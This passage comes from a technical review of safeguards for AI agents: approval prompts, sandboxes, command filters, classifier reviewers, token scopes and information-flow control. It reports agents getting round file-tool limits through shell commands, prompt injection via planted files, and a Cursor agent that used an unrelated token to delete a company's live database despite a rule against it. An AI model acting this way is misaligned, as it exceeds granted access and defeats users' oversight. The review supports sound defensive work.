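The session-aware rule covered 11 more attack actions than the read/write rule, with only nine more requests. The last row shows that it covered all 11 only because it treats a visit to a web page as a possible leak. This is reasonable because an agent can put private data in a web address, but the gain comes from tracking where data might go rather than from judging what the user can undo.

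The perfect score also covers only 29 of the 47 recorded runs in which attacks reached their goal, because the researchers couldn't link the others to a particular action. A request for approval doesn't stop an attack if the user clicks "yes". The recordings come from a single old model, so they can't show how the rule would work with agents that companies use in late 2026.

The results are discouraging for users who want fewer prompts. The session-aware rule and the read/write rule each produced about 1.6 prompts per harmless run. Of the 770 harmless runs in which the agent had originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a prompt under the session-aware rule, compared with 118 under the read/write rule. Saving a copy before private file edits removed only one prompt from the harmless runs.

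### Should a reversible action need approval?

Reversibility is an attractive basis for permission because the harness doesn't have to determine whether the agent is right, mistaken or under an attacker's control. Reversibility also doesn't depend on the quality of the model. As Zhai and colleagues put it, a better planner cannot unsend an email. This practical point holds, although their formal proof adds little because it follows directly from their definitions of the classes.

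A reversible action can still do serious harm before anyone reverses it. If the agent moves the client folder ten minutes before a meeting, the user may have no contract to show the client, even if they can restore every file that afternoon. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge this weakness in their classes, and say that the classes don't replace limits on severity or checks on whether the agent has permission.

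Someone also has to notice the mistake in time, and some users in the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected noticed late or never. "Act, then notify" relies on people reading the notices, which they are unlikely to do if the agent sends one for each of 1,000 files. Many small changes are also harder to reverse than one, because coworkers will have edited some of the files in the meantime.

A strict rule can also block work the user wants. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) presents a gate that looks for a way to undo each proposed change before the change runs. People who know the tools score each undo step from 0 to 1, and the whole sequence gets the lowest score. The gate refuses any sequence that scores below 0.8. If the agent proposes three changes with undo scores of 1, 0.9 and 0, the sequence scores 0 and the gate refuses it.

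Kang and colleagues tested the gate on six models in three simulated customer-service settings. Average task scores rose in eight of the 18 combinations. In airline bookings, the four weaker models improved and the two stronger ones got worse. In retail, the open model gpt-oss-120B's score fell from 0.455 to 0.213. The researchers note that task scores don't measure how much harm the gate prevented, and that any improvement might come just from blocking more calls. Even so, the drop suggests that refusing whatever the agent can't reverse is a poor rule for capable agents, since users sometimes ask for such actions, as the office worker did in requesting a message to the colleague.

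It makes sense for an agent to ask the user before doing something that can't be undone, but being able to undo a change isn't enough reason to make it without asking. If the agent makes restorable changes on its own, the harness should also limit how much it can change at once, and the user needs some way to discover a mistake before the recovery period ends.

Zhai and colleagues suggest postponing irreversible steps, which reduces the risk without forbidding them. The safe order described earlier already postpones the deletion of the client folder. The message to the colleague can also wait until the user has seen who can open the folder.

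## Limiting access with permissions, sandboxes and approval prompts

A harness can prevent damage by refusing to run a tool call. Up to seven limits may apply to a call between the model and a cloud service: instructions in the prompt, rules on file paths, filters on commands, an operating-system sandbox, approval by a person, approval by a classifier, and the permissions attached to a token. Few calls are subject to all seven. For example, the path rules, command filters and sandbox usually don't apply to a call that goes through a connector.

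### Instructions in the prompt

The simplest limit is a written instruction such as "never delete a file outside the client folder". The user can type it or keep it in a rules file that the harness adds to every prompt. An instruction can cover what no setting covers, such as which documents count as confidential, but it works only if the model follows it.

Li and colleagues judged such prompt instructions by the 1972 criteria for a reference monitor, the part of a system that checks every access. Programs must be unable to bypass the monitor or tamper with it, and it must be simple enough to verify. Prompt instructions fail all three tests because the model may ignore them, prompt injection can override them, and nobody can check in advance how a neural network will respond.

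Instructions can still help. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) gave coding agents the same rules file and tested whether they would cross a boundary when faced with a server address that refused them, a destructive shortcut, a planted instruction or a planted software package. Claude Code crossed no boundaries in 15 runs of each test. Most of the crossings came from OpenCode, another coding harness, running a DeepSeek model. However, 15 clean runs are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 18% on any one test.

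### Path rules on file tools

Harnesses have built-in tools for reading, writing and searching files. Because the harness runs these tools itself, it can check the path and operation before each call, then allow the call, prompt the user for approval or block it. Zhong and colleagues compared the local guardrails of six coding harnesses.

| Harness | File tools inside the project folder | File tools elsewhere | Default command filter | Sandbox for commands |
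|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Ask before writing | Ask | About 150 rules | Optional |
| Codex CLI | Allow | Ask before reading, refuse writing | 120 rules | On, with fallback |
| OpenCode | Allow | Ask | 10 rules | None |
| Gemini CLI | Ask before writing | Refuse | 75 rules | Optional |
| Cursor | Allow | Allow | None | On, with fallback |
| VS Code Copilot | Ask before writing | Refuse | 122 rules | Optional |

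"With fallback" means that when a command fails inside the sandbox, the harness offers to run it again outside. The Claude Code row describes manual approval, which is no longer the default on most plans.

Codex, OpenCode and Cursor let the agent change any file in the project folder without asking for approval. If the office worker opened the client folder as a project in one of them, the agent could overwrite the signed contract without an approval prompt. Claude Code and OpenCode accept rules for individual paths, so a user of either tool could protect the contract with a rule. Codex and Copilot offered no custom rules for their file tools.

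A path rule covers only the tool that implements it, so agents can get around it through the command line. Li and colleagues tested this in Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. They first replaced the model with a script that issued fixed tool calls, to see what each harness would block regardless of the model's choices. Gemini CLI's file tool refused to write outside the workspace even with approvals turned off, but a shell command could write to the same path. When the researchers then let the real model work on the task, it wrote the file through the shell in all five runs, in four of them after the file tool had refused.

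Web access had the same gap. The built-in fetch tools in Claude Code and Gemini CLI checked which server they were contacting, but a shell command could reach an internal server under all three harnesses. A sub-agent could write outside the workspace in exactly the cases where its parent agent could.

Li and colleagues counted 11 operating-system mechanisms that had a true equivalent in agents and 65 that were missing. For another 26, protection depended on the model's cooperation or on a check that could be bypassed by another route. They consider these 26 the most dangerous group because the system looks protected. Only four of the 11 equivalents are protections, and all four work at the boundary between the agent and the computer.

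A folder rule also doesn't cover copies in the cloud. Suppose the user blocks the agent from a `Contracts` folder on the laptop, and that folder syncs to Google Drive. The agent can still open the contracts through its Drive connector, which fetches them from Google's servers by file ID, so the call contains no local path for the rule to match. The user has to restrict the connector separately.

### Filters on shell commands

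A command filter compares a command's text with a list of patterns, then allows the command, refuses it or asks the user. Default filters can be large; Copilot's has 5,600 lines of code and Codex's has 4,700. Filters can catch obvious mistakes, such as a command to delete an entire drive.

The filter checks only the wording of a command, which doesn't reliably show what the command will do to the files. Different commands can delete the same file, and `python3 tidy.py` might rename files or erase them, depending on the script's contents. Adding more patterns to the filter doesn't solve this. Blocking every script would, but then the agent would have trouble handling 1,000 files.

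Users tend to loosen filters over time. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active command-line users had added their own rule allowing certain commands by June 2026. About 5% allowed every command, and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python, which Anthropic considers practically equivalent, because a Python script can do nearly anything the user can. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users allowed all commands that begin with "python". A filter can stop an accidental mistake, but it can't reliably keep an agent inside one folder.

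### Operating-system sandboxes

A sandbox limits what a command can do, however the command is written. The kernel, the core of the operating system, applies these limits to a process and any program it starts. For example, the kernel blocks a script from writing outside the permitted folders, whichever language the script uses.

Codex enforces its workspace limit this way and turns network access off by default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* says that the company's own staff can't turn the sandbox off, and that its network policy allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

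Even a working sandbox leaves the files inside it exposed. If the client folder is writable, a script can delete all 1,000 files without leaving the sandbox. A tighter sandbox may block legitimate work. Zhong and colleagues found that repeated offers to rerun failed commands outside the sandbox led users to disable it altogether.

The sandbox also doesn't cover the sync program, which uploads whatever the agent moves into a synced folder. A local sandbox doesn't limit what a valid cloud token can do either. When a connector sends Google a request to trash a folder, Google's servers carry out the operation, and the laptop's kernel can't prevent it. Turning off the network stops a sandboxed command from using a token it finds on the disk. But once the user allows connections to the cloud service, the sandbox generally can't distinguish a request to list files from a request to delete them,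 because both travel encrypted to the same address.

Tokens on the laptop therefore need their own protection. Li and colleagues found that under all three harnesses, a process could read secrets such as API keys from the settings of another process belonging to the same user. When the researchers asked for such a secret, the agent printed it in all five runs in Codex and four of five in Claude Code, but masked it in every run in Gemini CLI.

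### How much access a task uses

In *TClone*, Huang, Asch and colleagues (2026) measured how much system access desktop tasks need. They recorded which files were touched and which system calls were made by each task they used from OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer work. A system call is a request from a program to the kernel, for example to open a file.

An unrestricted computer exposed more than 400 system calls and over 100,000 files. The tasks used roughly a quarter of the calls and orders of magnitude fewer files, whether a person or an agent did the work, so most of the access could be removed without affecting these tasks.

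TClone, a research system, records what an application accesses while a person uses it normally. It turns the recording into a list of what an agent may use with that application, and the kernel enforces the list. The agent has no part in writing the list, so an attacker who has hijacked the agent can't use it to add permissions.

The recordings are incomplete because agents run scripts that people don't use. Changing system settings and installing software need a separate policy, since those tasks use files across the whole disk in no regular pattern. Huang and colleagues tested the system's speed and memory use but not how many harmful actions the permissions would block. Their measurement also counts a system file and a tax return equally and leaves out files available only through a cloud account. It shows that access is far too broad, but not how much damage a narrower list would prevent.

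### Approval by the user

The user may know something that isn't in any rule, such as that a contractor can open the destination folder. They can use that knowledge only if the approval prompt describes the action's effect, but many prompts show only a command.

Zhong and colleagues give an example in which a user asks Codex to replace one word in a file. The approval prompt contains a chain of commands that checks whether the file exists, edits it and searches it for the new word. The prompt also has an option to stop asking about `sed -i`, a command that edits files in place. Choosing that option would let the agent use `sed -i` on other files without a prompt.

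Frequent prompts lead to approval fatigue, in which people stop reading what they approve. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Most commands are harmless, so this rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replace one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

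People might be more careful with their own files than with a test project, so 13.6% may be too low for ordinary use. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was promoting an automatic replacement. But the drop over a session is consistent with fatigue, and an office worker who had to approve 1,000 uploads one by one would face far more than 50 prompts.

Users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. Some may prefer a different approach, but the difference suggests that people read plans more closely than individual requests. For the client folder, a single prompt could show the number of files, the destination, who can open it and which files the agent intends to delete.

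A user who regrets approving a task may not be able to stop it. In all five of Li and colleagues' test runs, Claude Code's tool for stopping a background task reported success, but the process kept running.

### Approval by a classifier

Anthropic and OpenAI have responded to approval fatigue by having a model review actions in the user's place. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the process:

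1. Reading and searching need no review, and neither do edits that the agent makes with the file tools inside the project folder.
2. For other actions, a classifier first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking.
3. If the first answer is to block, the same classifier reasons through the case before making the final decision.
4. If it blocks the action, the agent looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness returns to asking the user.

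The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. This prevents the agent from arguing for a bad action and keeps text planted in a file away from the classifier. But the classifier also misses useful facts, such as a tool result showing that the contractor can open the destination folder. Anthropic has since added some context for programmers, such as whether a code repository is public.

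The first step relies on version control so that people can review edits. That is reasonable for software projects, but a client folder on a laptop may have no version history, and the agent could overwrite a contract there without review.

Codex's reviewer has a narrower job. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer replaces the person who approves requests to leave the sandbox but doesn't change the sandbox's limits. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate its workload with 10,000 actions from internal use, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and went unreviewed. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. Only three of the denials ended with a question to the user. If the client folder is inside the writable workspace, the reviewer doesn't check a decision to delete it.

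Both companies have published error rates:

| Reviewer | Test cases | Dangerous actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode | 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | 17% |
| Claude Code auto mode | 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 5.7% |
| Claude Code auto mode, August 2026 | The dangerous commands shown to 1,053 testers | 11% |
| Claude Code auto mode, August 2026 | Synthetic attacks from Apollo Research | 7% |
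| Codex Auto-review | Synthetic actions that went beyond the user's request | 9.7% |
| Codex Auto-review | Synthetic prompt injections, three types of attack | 0.7% |
| Codex Auto-review | Synthetic prompt injections, all types of attack | 9.8% |

Neither reviewer interrupts much harmless work. Claude Code's reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls from Anthropic employees, and the Codex reviewer rejected 0.9% of a sample of actions that OpenAI staff had approved. The error rates don't show which product is safer, because each company used its own tests.

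The 17% figure is the most relevant to accidents because it comes from real mistakes, but with only 52 cases the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. It treated one user's request to "Clean up the PR", meaning a set of proposed code changes, as consent to overwrite the project's history, and it could misread "Remove duplicates" in a similar way.

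*Ajar* (2026), an outside study of agent defences, found that Claude Code's auto mode allowed every call it was shown when the instruction came from the user's own message. This is partly by design, since auto mode treats an explicit request as permission, although Anthropic says the classifier should block sending private data outside even when the user asks for it. The office worker asked to upload the whole folder to the company drive, so a classifier might well allow the upload of the password list.

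Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work could account for some of the gap. The company still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

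A reviewing model can also fail to answer. Li and colleagues replayed five kinds of failure, including empty replies and dropped connections, to the reviewers in Claude Code and Codex, and both blocked the action every time. However, the Codex reviewer receives the agent's justification and tool results, so text from the agent or a planted file could influence its decision. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled this reviewer into approving commands, and they warn against treating it as a guarantee.

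Clearer rules can help models judge which actions need approval. Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, tested models as reviewers on 2,643 synthetic tool calls governed by 28 rules. Each of the 23 models available for the comparison caught a larger share of risky calls when the rules included examples of what they do and don't cover. One model's catch rate rose from 89.3% to 98.2%, and the share of harmless actions it needlessly interrupted fell from 30.6% to 4.8%. These numbers may not carry over to real use, because the calls were synthetic and Beno works for a company called Agent Approve. Even so, a firm could reasonably add an example to its rules, such as "uploading to a folder that outsiders can open needs approval".

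### The token's scope

When a request reaches the cloud service, the provider checks the token's scope, which lists the actions the token permits. This check applies to every request that uses the token, whether it comes from a connector, a script or someone who stole the token. Of the seven limits, only this one still works after every check on the laptop has failed.

The provider can't tell whether a permitted request is a mistake. A scope that covers trashing files covers trashing the wrong ones too. The available scopes may also be broader than the task, as these examples show:

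| Service | Broad access | Narrower access | What the narrower access still allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Drive | `drive`, for all files the user can reach | `drive.file`, for files the app created or the user opened with it | Deleting and sharing those files |
| OneDrive | `Files.ReadWrite.All`, for all files the user can reach | `Files.ReadWrite.AppFolder`, for the app's own folder | Overwriting and deleting files in that folder |
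| Dropbox | Access to the full Dropbox | Access to an app folder, with `files.content.write` but without `sharing.write` | Overwriting and deleting files in that folder |

A company that builds its own connector can choose which scopes to request, but someone who installs a ready-made one usually has to accept the scopes it requests.

### How one token deleted a company's database

PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, lost its live database on April 24, 2026, according to the AI Incident Database. Its founder was using Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6. Jer Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* gives this sequence:

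1. The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, which is a test version of the system, when a login credential didn't match.
2. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider.
3. It searched for a token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to manage web domains.
4. It sent Railway a single request to delete the volume, which held the live database. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the volume's backups.

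When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. It also quoted an instruction against destructive commands that it had failed to follow. As in the earlier cases, the agent's explanation is weak evidence, but the deletion request isn't in dispute, since Railway published it too.

The token gave the agent far more authority than the task or the domain work required. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab's write-up of the incident for Railway, confirms that the token covered everything in the customer's account. Crane complained that Railway's tokens couldn't be restricted by operation, environment or resource. Railway replied that it also offers tokens limited to a single workspace, project or even environment, but admitted that its set-up process didn't make the choice clear. Crane's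 complaint still holds for operations, because those tokens limit only where a request can act. Detailed permissions are available only through the separate sign-in system for outside apps. Even a project token might therefore have allowed a deletion if the domain work required access to the live environment.

Railway's website would have given Crane 48 hours to undo the same deletion, but the agent used an older API that deleted the volume immediately. An agent can bypass a delay that applies to only one interface, just as it can bypass a path rule that applies to only one file tool.

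Crane wrote his post before he knew whether Railway could recover the data. PocketOS had gone back to a three-month-old backup, and he had spent Saturday helping rental firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that both Crane and Railway confirmed that Railway then restored the database, which took 30 minutes once its chief executive was in contact with Crane. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete.

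Railway had kept separate disaster backups at another site, but its customer could not see or restore them. The company has since added the 48-hour delay to deletions made through its API, and it now delays deleting backups too. These changes would make a similar mistake easier to undo, but an agent with a broad token could still make it.

### Minimum access for the client folder

The office worker's task needs much less access than most agents start with. The following setup assumes that the company has built its own Google Drive connector:

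- **Client folder:** The agent's commands can read this folder but not change it. They can write only to a separate work folder, which holds the file list and checksums and doesn't sync to the cloud.
- **Rest of the laptop:** The sandbox blocks other personal folders, saved tokens and the harness's own settings. Commands have no network access, and the agent can't control the browser or screen.
- **Google Drive:** The token has the `drive.file` scope, not `drive`. The connector creates a new private folder and uploads the files there.
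- **Connector tools:** The agent can create a folder, upload a file and read a file's checksum. The connector offers no tool for sharing, moving, trashing or deleting, because `drive.file` would allow these operations on the uploaded files.
- **Message:** The agent drafts the text and the user sends it. Google's `gmail.send` scope would let the agent write to anyone, not just the colleague.

Once the checksums match, the harness shows the user one list of originals and duplicates to delete. If the user approves, a fixed script checks that the listed files haven't changed, then deletes exactly those files. The user then takes the password list and the contract out of the new cloud folder, moves the rest to the shared location and revokes the token.

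This leaves the user to approve the deletions, share the folder and send the message, but the agent can't delete the originals without approval, change anything already on the drive or give the contractor access. If a ready-made connector requests the full `drive` scope, the user can turn off its sharing and deleting tools if the harness allows it, but any other program that obtains the token can still use it to share and delete files.

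The setup doesn't control what the agent writes in the files it uploads, so a password could still reach the contractor through an index of the folder, as in the earlier example.

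## Tracking where data came from before it is sent

A connector that can upload files but can't share them may still upload a file with a password in it. Permissions control which operations an agent can perform, but they don't track what the agent read before it wrote the file. With information-flow control, the harness labels data when it enters through a source, carries the labels along as the agent works, and checks them before any data reaches a sink.

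### Labels and the joining rule

Each item of data gets two labels. The secrecy label lists who may read the item, and the item must not reach anyone else. The trust label shows whether an outsider could have written any of the item, and untrusted data must not influence an action that needs reliable input. *SPA* (2026) explains that both ideas come from older security models.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, work out how to apply these labels to agents. A result takes the most restrictive labels of its inputs. If the agent makes a result *y* from inputs *x₁* to *xₙ*, then:

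> Readers(y) = Readers(x₁) ∩ Readers(x₂) ∩ … ∩ Readers(xₙ)
>
> Trusted(y) = Trusted(x₁) and Trusted(x₂) and … and Trusted(xₙ)

The symbol ∩ means that only people who appear in every set are included. Before a call that would let other people read *y*, the harness checks that Recipients ⊆ Readers(y), meaning that every recipient is a permitted reader. Before a consequential action, such as deleting a file, the harness separately checks that no untrusted data influenced the call.

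Suppose that only the office worker and the colleague may read the contract in the client folder. The request itself carries no restriction.

1. The agent reads the contract, so Readers(contract) = {user, colleague}.
2. It writes a summary based on the contract and the request. The summary inherits the contract's label, so Readers(summary) = {user, colleague}.
3. It sends the summary to the colleague. The only recipient is a permitted reader, and the call passes.
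4. It tries to save a copy in the folder shared with the contractor. The contractor isn't a permitted reader, so the harness stops the call.

The harness treats a paraphrase of the contract the same as a copy, because it doesn't have to recognise the contract's wording in the summary. It also treats the summary the same whether the agent was careless or tricked. If the agent had opened the outsider's PDF first, the summary would also be untrusted, and a policy that treats sending messages as consequential would block even the message to the colleague.

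### Over-tainting and declassification

Suppose the agent has read the contract and then tries to save a note in the shared folder that says "Upload complete, 1,000 files". The note contains nothing from the contract, but a model's output depends on its whole prompt, and the harness can't determine which parts the model used. It therefore treats everything in the prompt as an input, gives the note the contract's label and blocks the save. This is called over-tainting, from "taint", the security term for a restrictive label that spreads.

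*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) proves that the agent can't clear such a block by reading more, because the joining rule never adds a permitted reader. Over a long task, the set of permitted readers can shrink until the agent may write only to the user.

Declassification is a deliberate exception that releases specific data to people outside its label. The equivalent for the trust label is endorsement, which *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) defines as treating selected untrusted data as trusted for a stated purpose. APPA supports several ways to get the note through:

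- An authority approves this one call, in its exact form. The labels stay as they were, so the next note needs its own approval.
- A fixed program produces a clean version. For the note, it could count the files and put the number into a standard sentence.
- The agent reads the contract in a temporary branch of the session. Only an answer from a fixed list comes back, and the main session keeps its old labels.

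The exception has to be narrow, or the agent could use permission meant for the note to release the summary. *Agent libOS* (2026) ties each release to one actor, one destination, the exact content and specific versions of the source files, and allows it only once.

The authority should be someone entitled to decide who sees the contract. The office worker can read it but may have no right to show it to a contractor, so a firm would need to name someone who has that right. The agent shouldn't authorise its own releases. In *SafeFlow* (2026), a model can point to evidence that a release is safe, but its explanation isn't enough to authorise one. Kravchenko and colleagues allow a second model to act as the authority within limits set in advance, so the release is only as reliable as that model.

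Untrusted data must not influence the decision either, or whoever wrote the PDF could request the release. If the authority is a person, each exception requires another approval prompt, which adds to the user's fatigue. But this prompt can show the name of the restricted file and the person who lacks access, which makes it more informative than a shell command.

In APPA's tests, no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs, and agents completed between 64.2% and 91% of their tasks. The researchers wrote one of the two benchmarks, and the corresponding author works for Archestra, a software company, so the result needs independent confirmation.

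### CaMeL fixes the plan before reading anything

CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. For the client folder, it would work like this:

1. A planning model sees the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, but no files. It writes a short Python program that lists the files, compares fingerprints, uploads the folder and messages the colleague.
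2. An interpreter runs the program. It tags output from untrusted sources with "capabilities", which are labels that later checks can use.
3. If a step requires reading a document, a second, "quarantined" model does it. That model has no tools, and its answer goes into one of the program's variables, which the planning model never sees.
4. Before each tool call, a policy written in Python inspects the call and its arguments, then allows or refuses it.

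The guarantee is control-flow integrity, which *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) defines as keeping execution within a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information. A sentence in the outsider's PDF can't add a sharing call to the program, even if it would persuade a model.

The PDF can still change the values the program uses. If the plan takes the colleague's address from a document, the quarantined model could return the attacker's address, and the planned message would go there. The policies in step 4 are meant to prevent this, and *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) points out that CaMeL does no data-flow checks without them. The policies also guard against accidents. If the planner misjudges who can open the destination, it will write a program that uploads the password list, and the interpreter will run it unless a policy blocks it.

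According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), those policies check each call as it happens, with little regard for the order of events. A rule such as "delete an original only after checking its copy" is therefore harder to write and needs additional mechanisms. The guarantee may also fail when agents work together. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* finds that a group of agents can lack control-flow integrity even if each agent has it alone. A firm with one agent for laptops and another for the cloud drive therefore couldn't assume that the two are safe together.

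A fixed plan works for removing files with identical fingerprints, because the same loop handles any folder. But some tasks don't fit a fixed plan. For example, if the user asks the agent to follow the handover instructions in a document, the planner can't write the steps without reading the document.

### Fides checks labels at every step

Fides, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the model choose each call after seeing the result of the last one. When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the conversation has so far, Fides avoids over-tainting by storing the data in a variable and showing the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading the contents, for example to forward an email.

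When the model needs information about hidden data, it can query a separate model that has no tools. The design can restrict the answer to a set format, such as yes or no. A policy might accept a yes-or-no answer derived from an untrusted document because one bit is too little to carry an instruction. The answer can still be false, as Kravchenko and colleagues note about a similar mechanism. For example, text in the outsider's PDF could cause the separate model to wrongly classify the file as a duplicate.

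Fides guarantees "explicit secrecy", which means secret data can't flow directly to anywhere unauthorised people can read it. The guarantee doesn't cover what someone could infer from the agent's choice of tool calls. It also depends on correct labels, a trustworthy user and accurate descriptions of what each tool reads and writes.

Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo, the prompt-injection benchmark, with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Without any defence, 152 injections succeeded. Hiding data without checking policies cut this to 21. With policy checks, none succeeded, but the same was true of a basic agent that had the checks and no hiding. The checks provided the security, and hiding allowed the agent to finish more of its work:

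| Tasks completed, no attack | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent, with checks | Fides, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average of the four | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

Fides beat the basic agent with checks by about 8 points on average, but it completed far fewer tasks than the agent without protection. With OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, its lead was 16 points because o1 handled the variables better. Both models are old by late 2026, and newer ones may lose fewer tasks to the protection. They will still lose some, because many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policies are meant to prevent.

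The perfect security score depends on how the researchers assigned the labels. AgentDojo doesn't provide any, so they marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. A company wouldn't know in advance where attacks will appear. The researchers also excluded attacks that only altered text, such as by falsifying a summary, after checking by hand the few cases the benchmark had scored as successful. The score therefore shows that the checks work when the labels are right.

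In May 2026, Microsoft added Fides to its toolkit for building agents as an experimental feature (Microsoft, *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent*, 2026). If a call breaks a policy, the harness can ask the user instead of refusing. But a data source that the developer forgot to label counts as trusted and public, so a developer who adds a connector for the company drive without labelling its output would get no warning when the agent sends the contract through a public channel.

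### FlowSeal checks who owns the data

Shim and colleagues published the FlowSeal defence in September 2026 along with their three indirect attacks, including the one in which an agent wrote about a man's diagnosis on a shared page. FlowSeal protects against people who ask for data in misleading ways, but it does not address prompt injection.

The system keeps a register of sensitive records, listing each record's owner and the people who may receive it. When the agent reads something, code outside the model notes which records it contains. When the agent tries to write or share something, the same code checks the destination. It allows approved recipients and refuses blocked ones. For anyone else, a separate model compares the proposed text with the protected records and classifies it as "safe" or "blocked". This model never sees the conversation, so an outsider can't use it to persuade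 the model to approve the text. After a refusal, the agent can ask the record's owner for consent.

Shim and colleagues prove that protected data can't reach an unauthorised recipient unless the checker makes a mistake. This is a large exception, because the labels only determine when a check is needed, and a language model makes the difficult decision of whether sending the data is safe. They tested the shared-page attack with the checker replaced by a fixed answer. When the answer was always "safe", 24.9% of the sensitive items leaked. Always answering "blocked" reduced this to 1.3%, but the agent then completed none of its harmless tasks.

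In tests that used DeepSeek-V3.2 for the agent, that model held leaks to between 0.5% and 2.3% of sensitive items across the three attacks, a small fraction of the rate under written instructions alone. On real Gmail and Notion accounts, the attack that reveals facts through deletions leaked 34.7% of items under an earlier defence and none under FlowSeal, although this smaller test counted only facts that appeared word for word. The checker's main weakness is paraphrase, and Shim and colleagues suspect that an attacker could also split one fact across several harmless-looking messages.

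Agents with FlowSeal completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, none of which required sensitive data. This was close to the best result for any defence in the comparison (75.9%). When the owner was willing to share data, agents with FlowSeal delivered only 32.7% of the authorised items, compared with 61.0% to 85.6% under the other defences, mainly because they asked for consent less often. The agent might therefore not send the contract even when the office worker wants the colleague to have it.

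FlowSeal's tests don't include Fides, but Shim and colleagues argue that Fides would be vulnerable to their attacks because it relies on the model to enforce its policies. Costa and colleagues, however, describe Fides's enforcement as a fixed check that runs before each tool call. If the diagnosis carried the right list of readers, that check should stop the agent from writing it on the former wife's page.

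### Labels for files that move

All of these systems require information about who may read a file, which a laptop often lacks. A cloud file has a sharing list, but the contract on the laptop has only the permissions of the user's account. If the harness applies those permissions literally, only the user may read any of the 1,000 files, and the harness will block every upload to a shared folder. If it treats unlabelled files as public, it won't protect any of them. APPA marks such data as "unknown" and looks for a label only when a check requires one. If it finds none, it refuses the call. Someone still has to supply a rule, such as a default for each client folder.

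Sharing settings can also change during a task. Suppose the agent reads the contract at 10:00, when the colleague has access, and the firm removes that access at 10:05. A message to the colleague at 10:10 would still pass a check against the label from 10:00. The harness can look up the settings again just before sending, but it can't control what happens afterwards. If the agent uploads the contract to a private folder and a manager later adds the contractor to that folder, the contractor gains access to the contract without a tool call that the harness could check.

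Uploading a file to Google Drive can erase its label, because the file takes on the destination folder's permissions. If a contract is uploaded to a folder that ten people can open, a harness that reads the sharing list will later treat all ten as authorized to see it. The check should have blocked the upload. To catch uploads through a synced folder too, the harness has to treat that folder as a sink and look up who can open its cloud copy.

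Shell commands are also difficult to label. Costa and colleagues give a tool's output the labels of everything the tool might have read. If a command can access the whole disk, its output could inherit the tax returns' labels, even if the command only counted files. A sandbox that restricts the command to the client folder would therefore make the labels more useful as well as limiting damage.

Some calls move data that the model never reads. An agent can share a Drive file using only its ID, so the file's contents may not have affected the conversation's labels. Kravchenko and colleagues show that before a call that both reads and sends data, the system must check the label of the data the call will fetch as well as the conversation's labels. Otherwise the agent could share the password list without opening it.

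### Influence without copying

An agent can reveal a secret without writing it down. Suppose it reads the contract, learns that the client is about to leave, and creates a folder called "Archive" instead of "Current clients". The contractor can see the folder's name and infer that the client is leaving. Preventing every leak of this kind would mean forbidding almost any visible action after the agent has read something secret, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive.

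NeuroTaint, the system presented in *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026), tries to detect such influence from the log of a finished run. It builds a graph of where data came from, including notes that the agent saved in one session and used in another. For each sensitive call, it first looks for similar wording or meaning in the sources. If it finds none, it checks whether the agent would still have made the call if neutral text had replaced the suspicious source. If not, it counts the call as influenced by that source.

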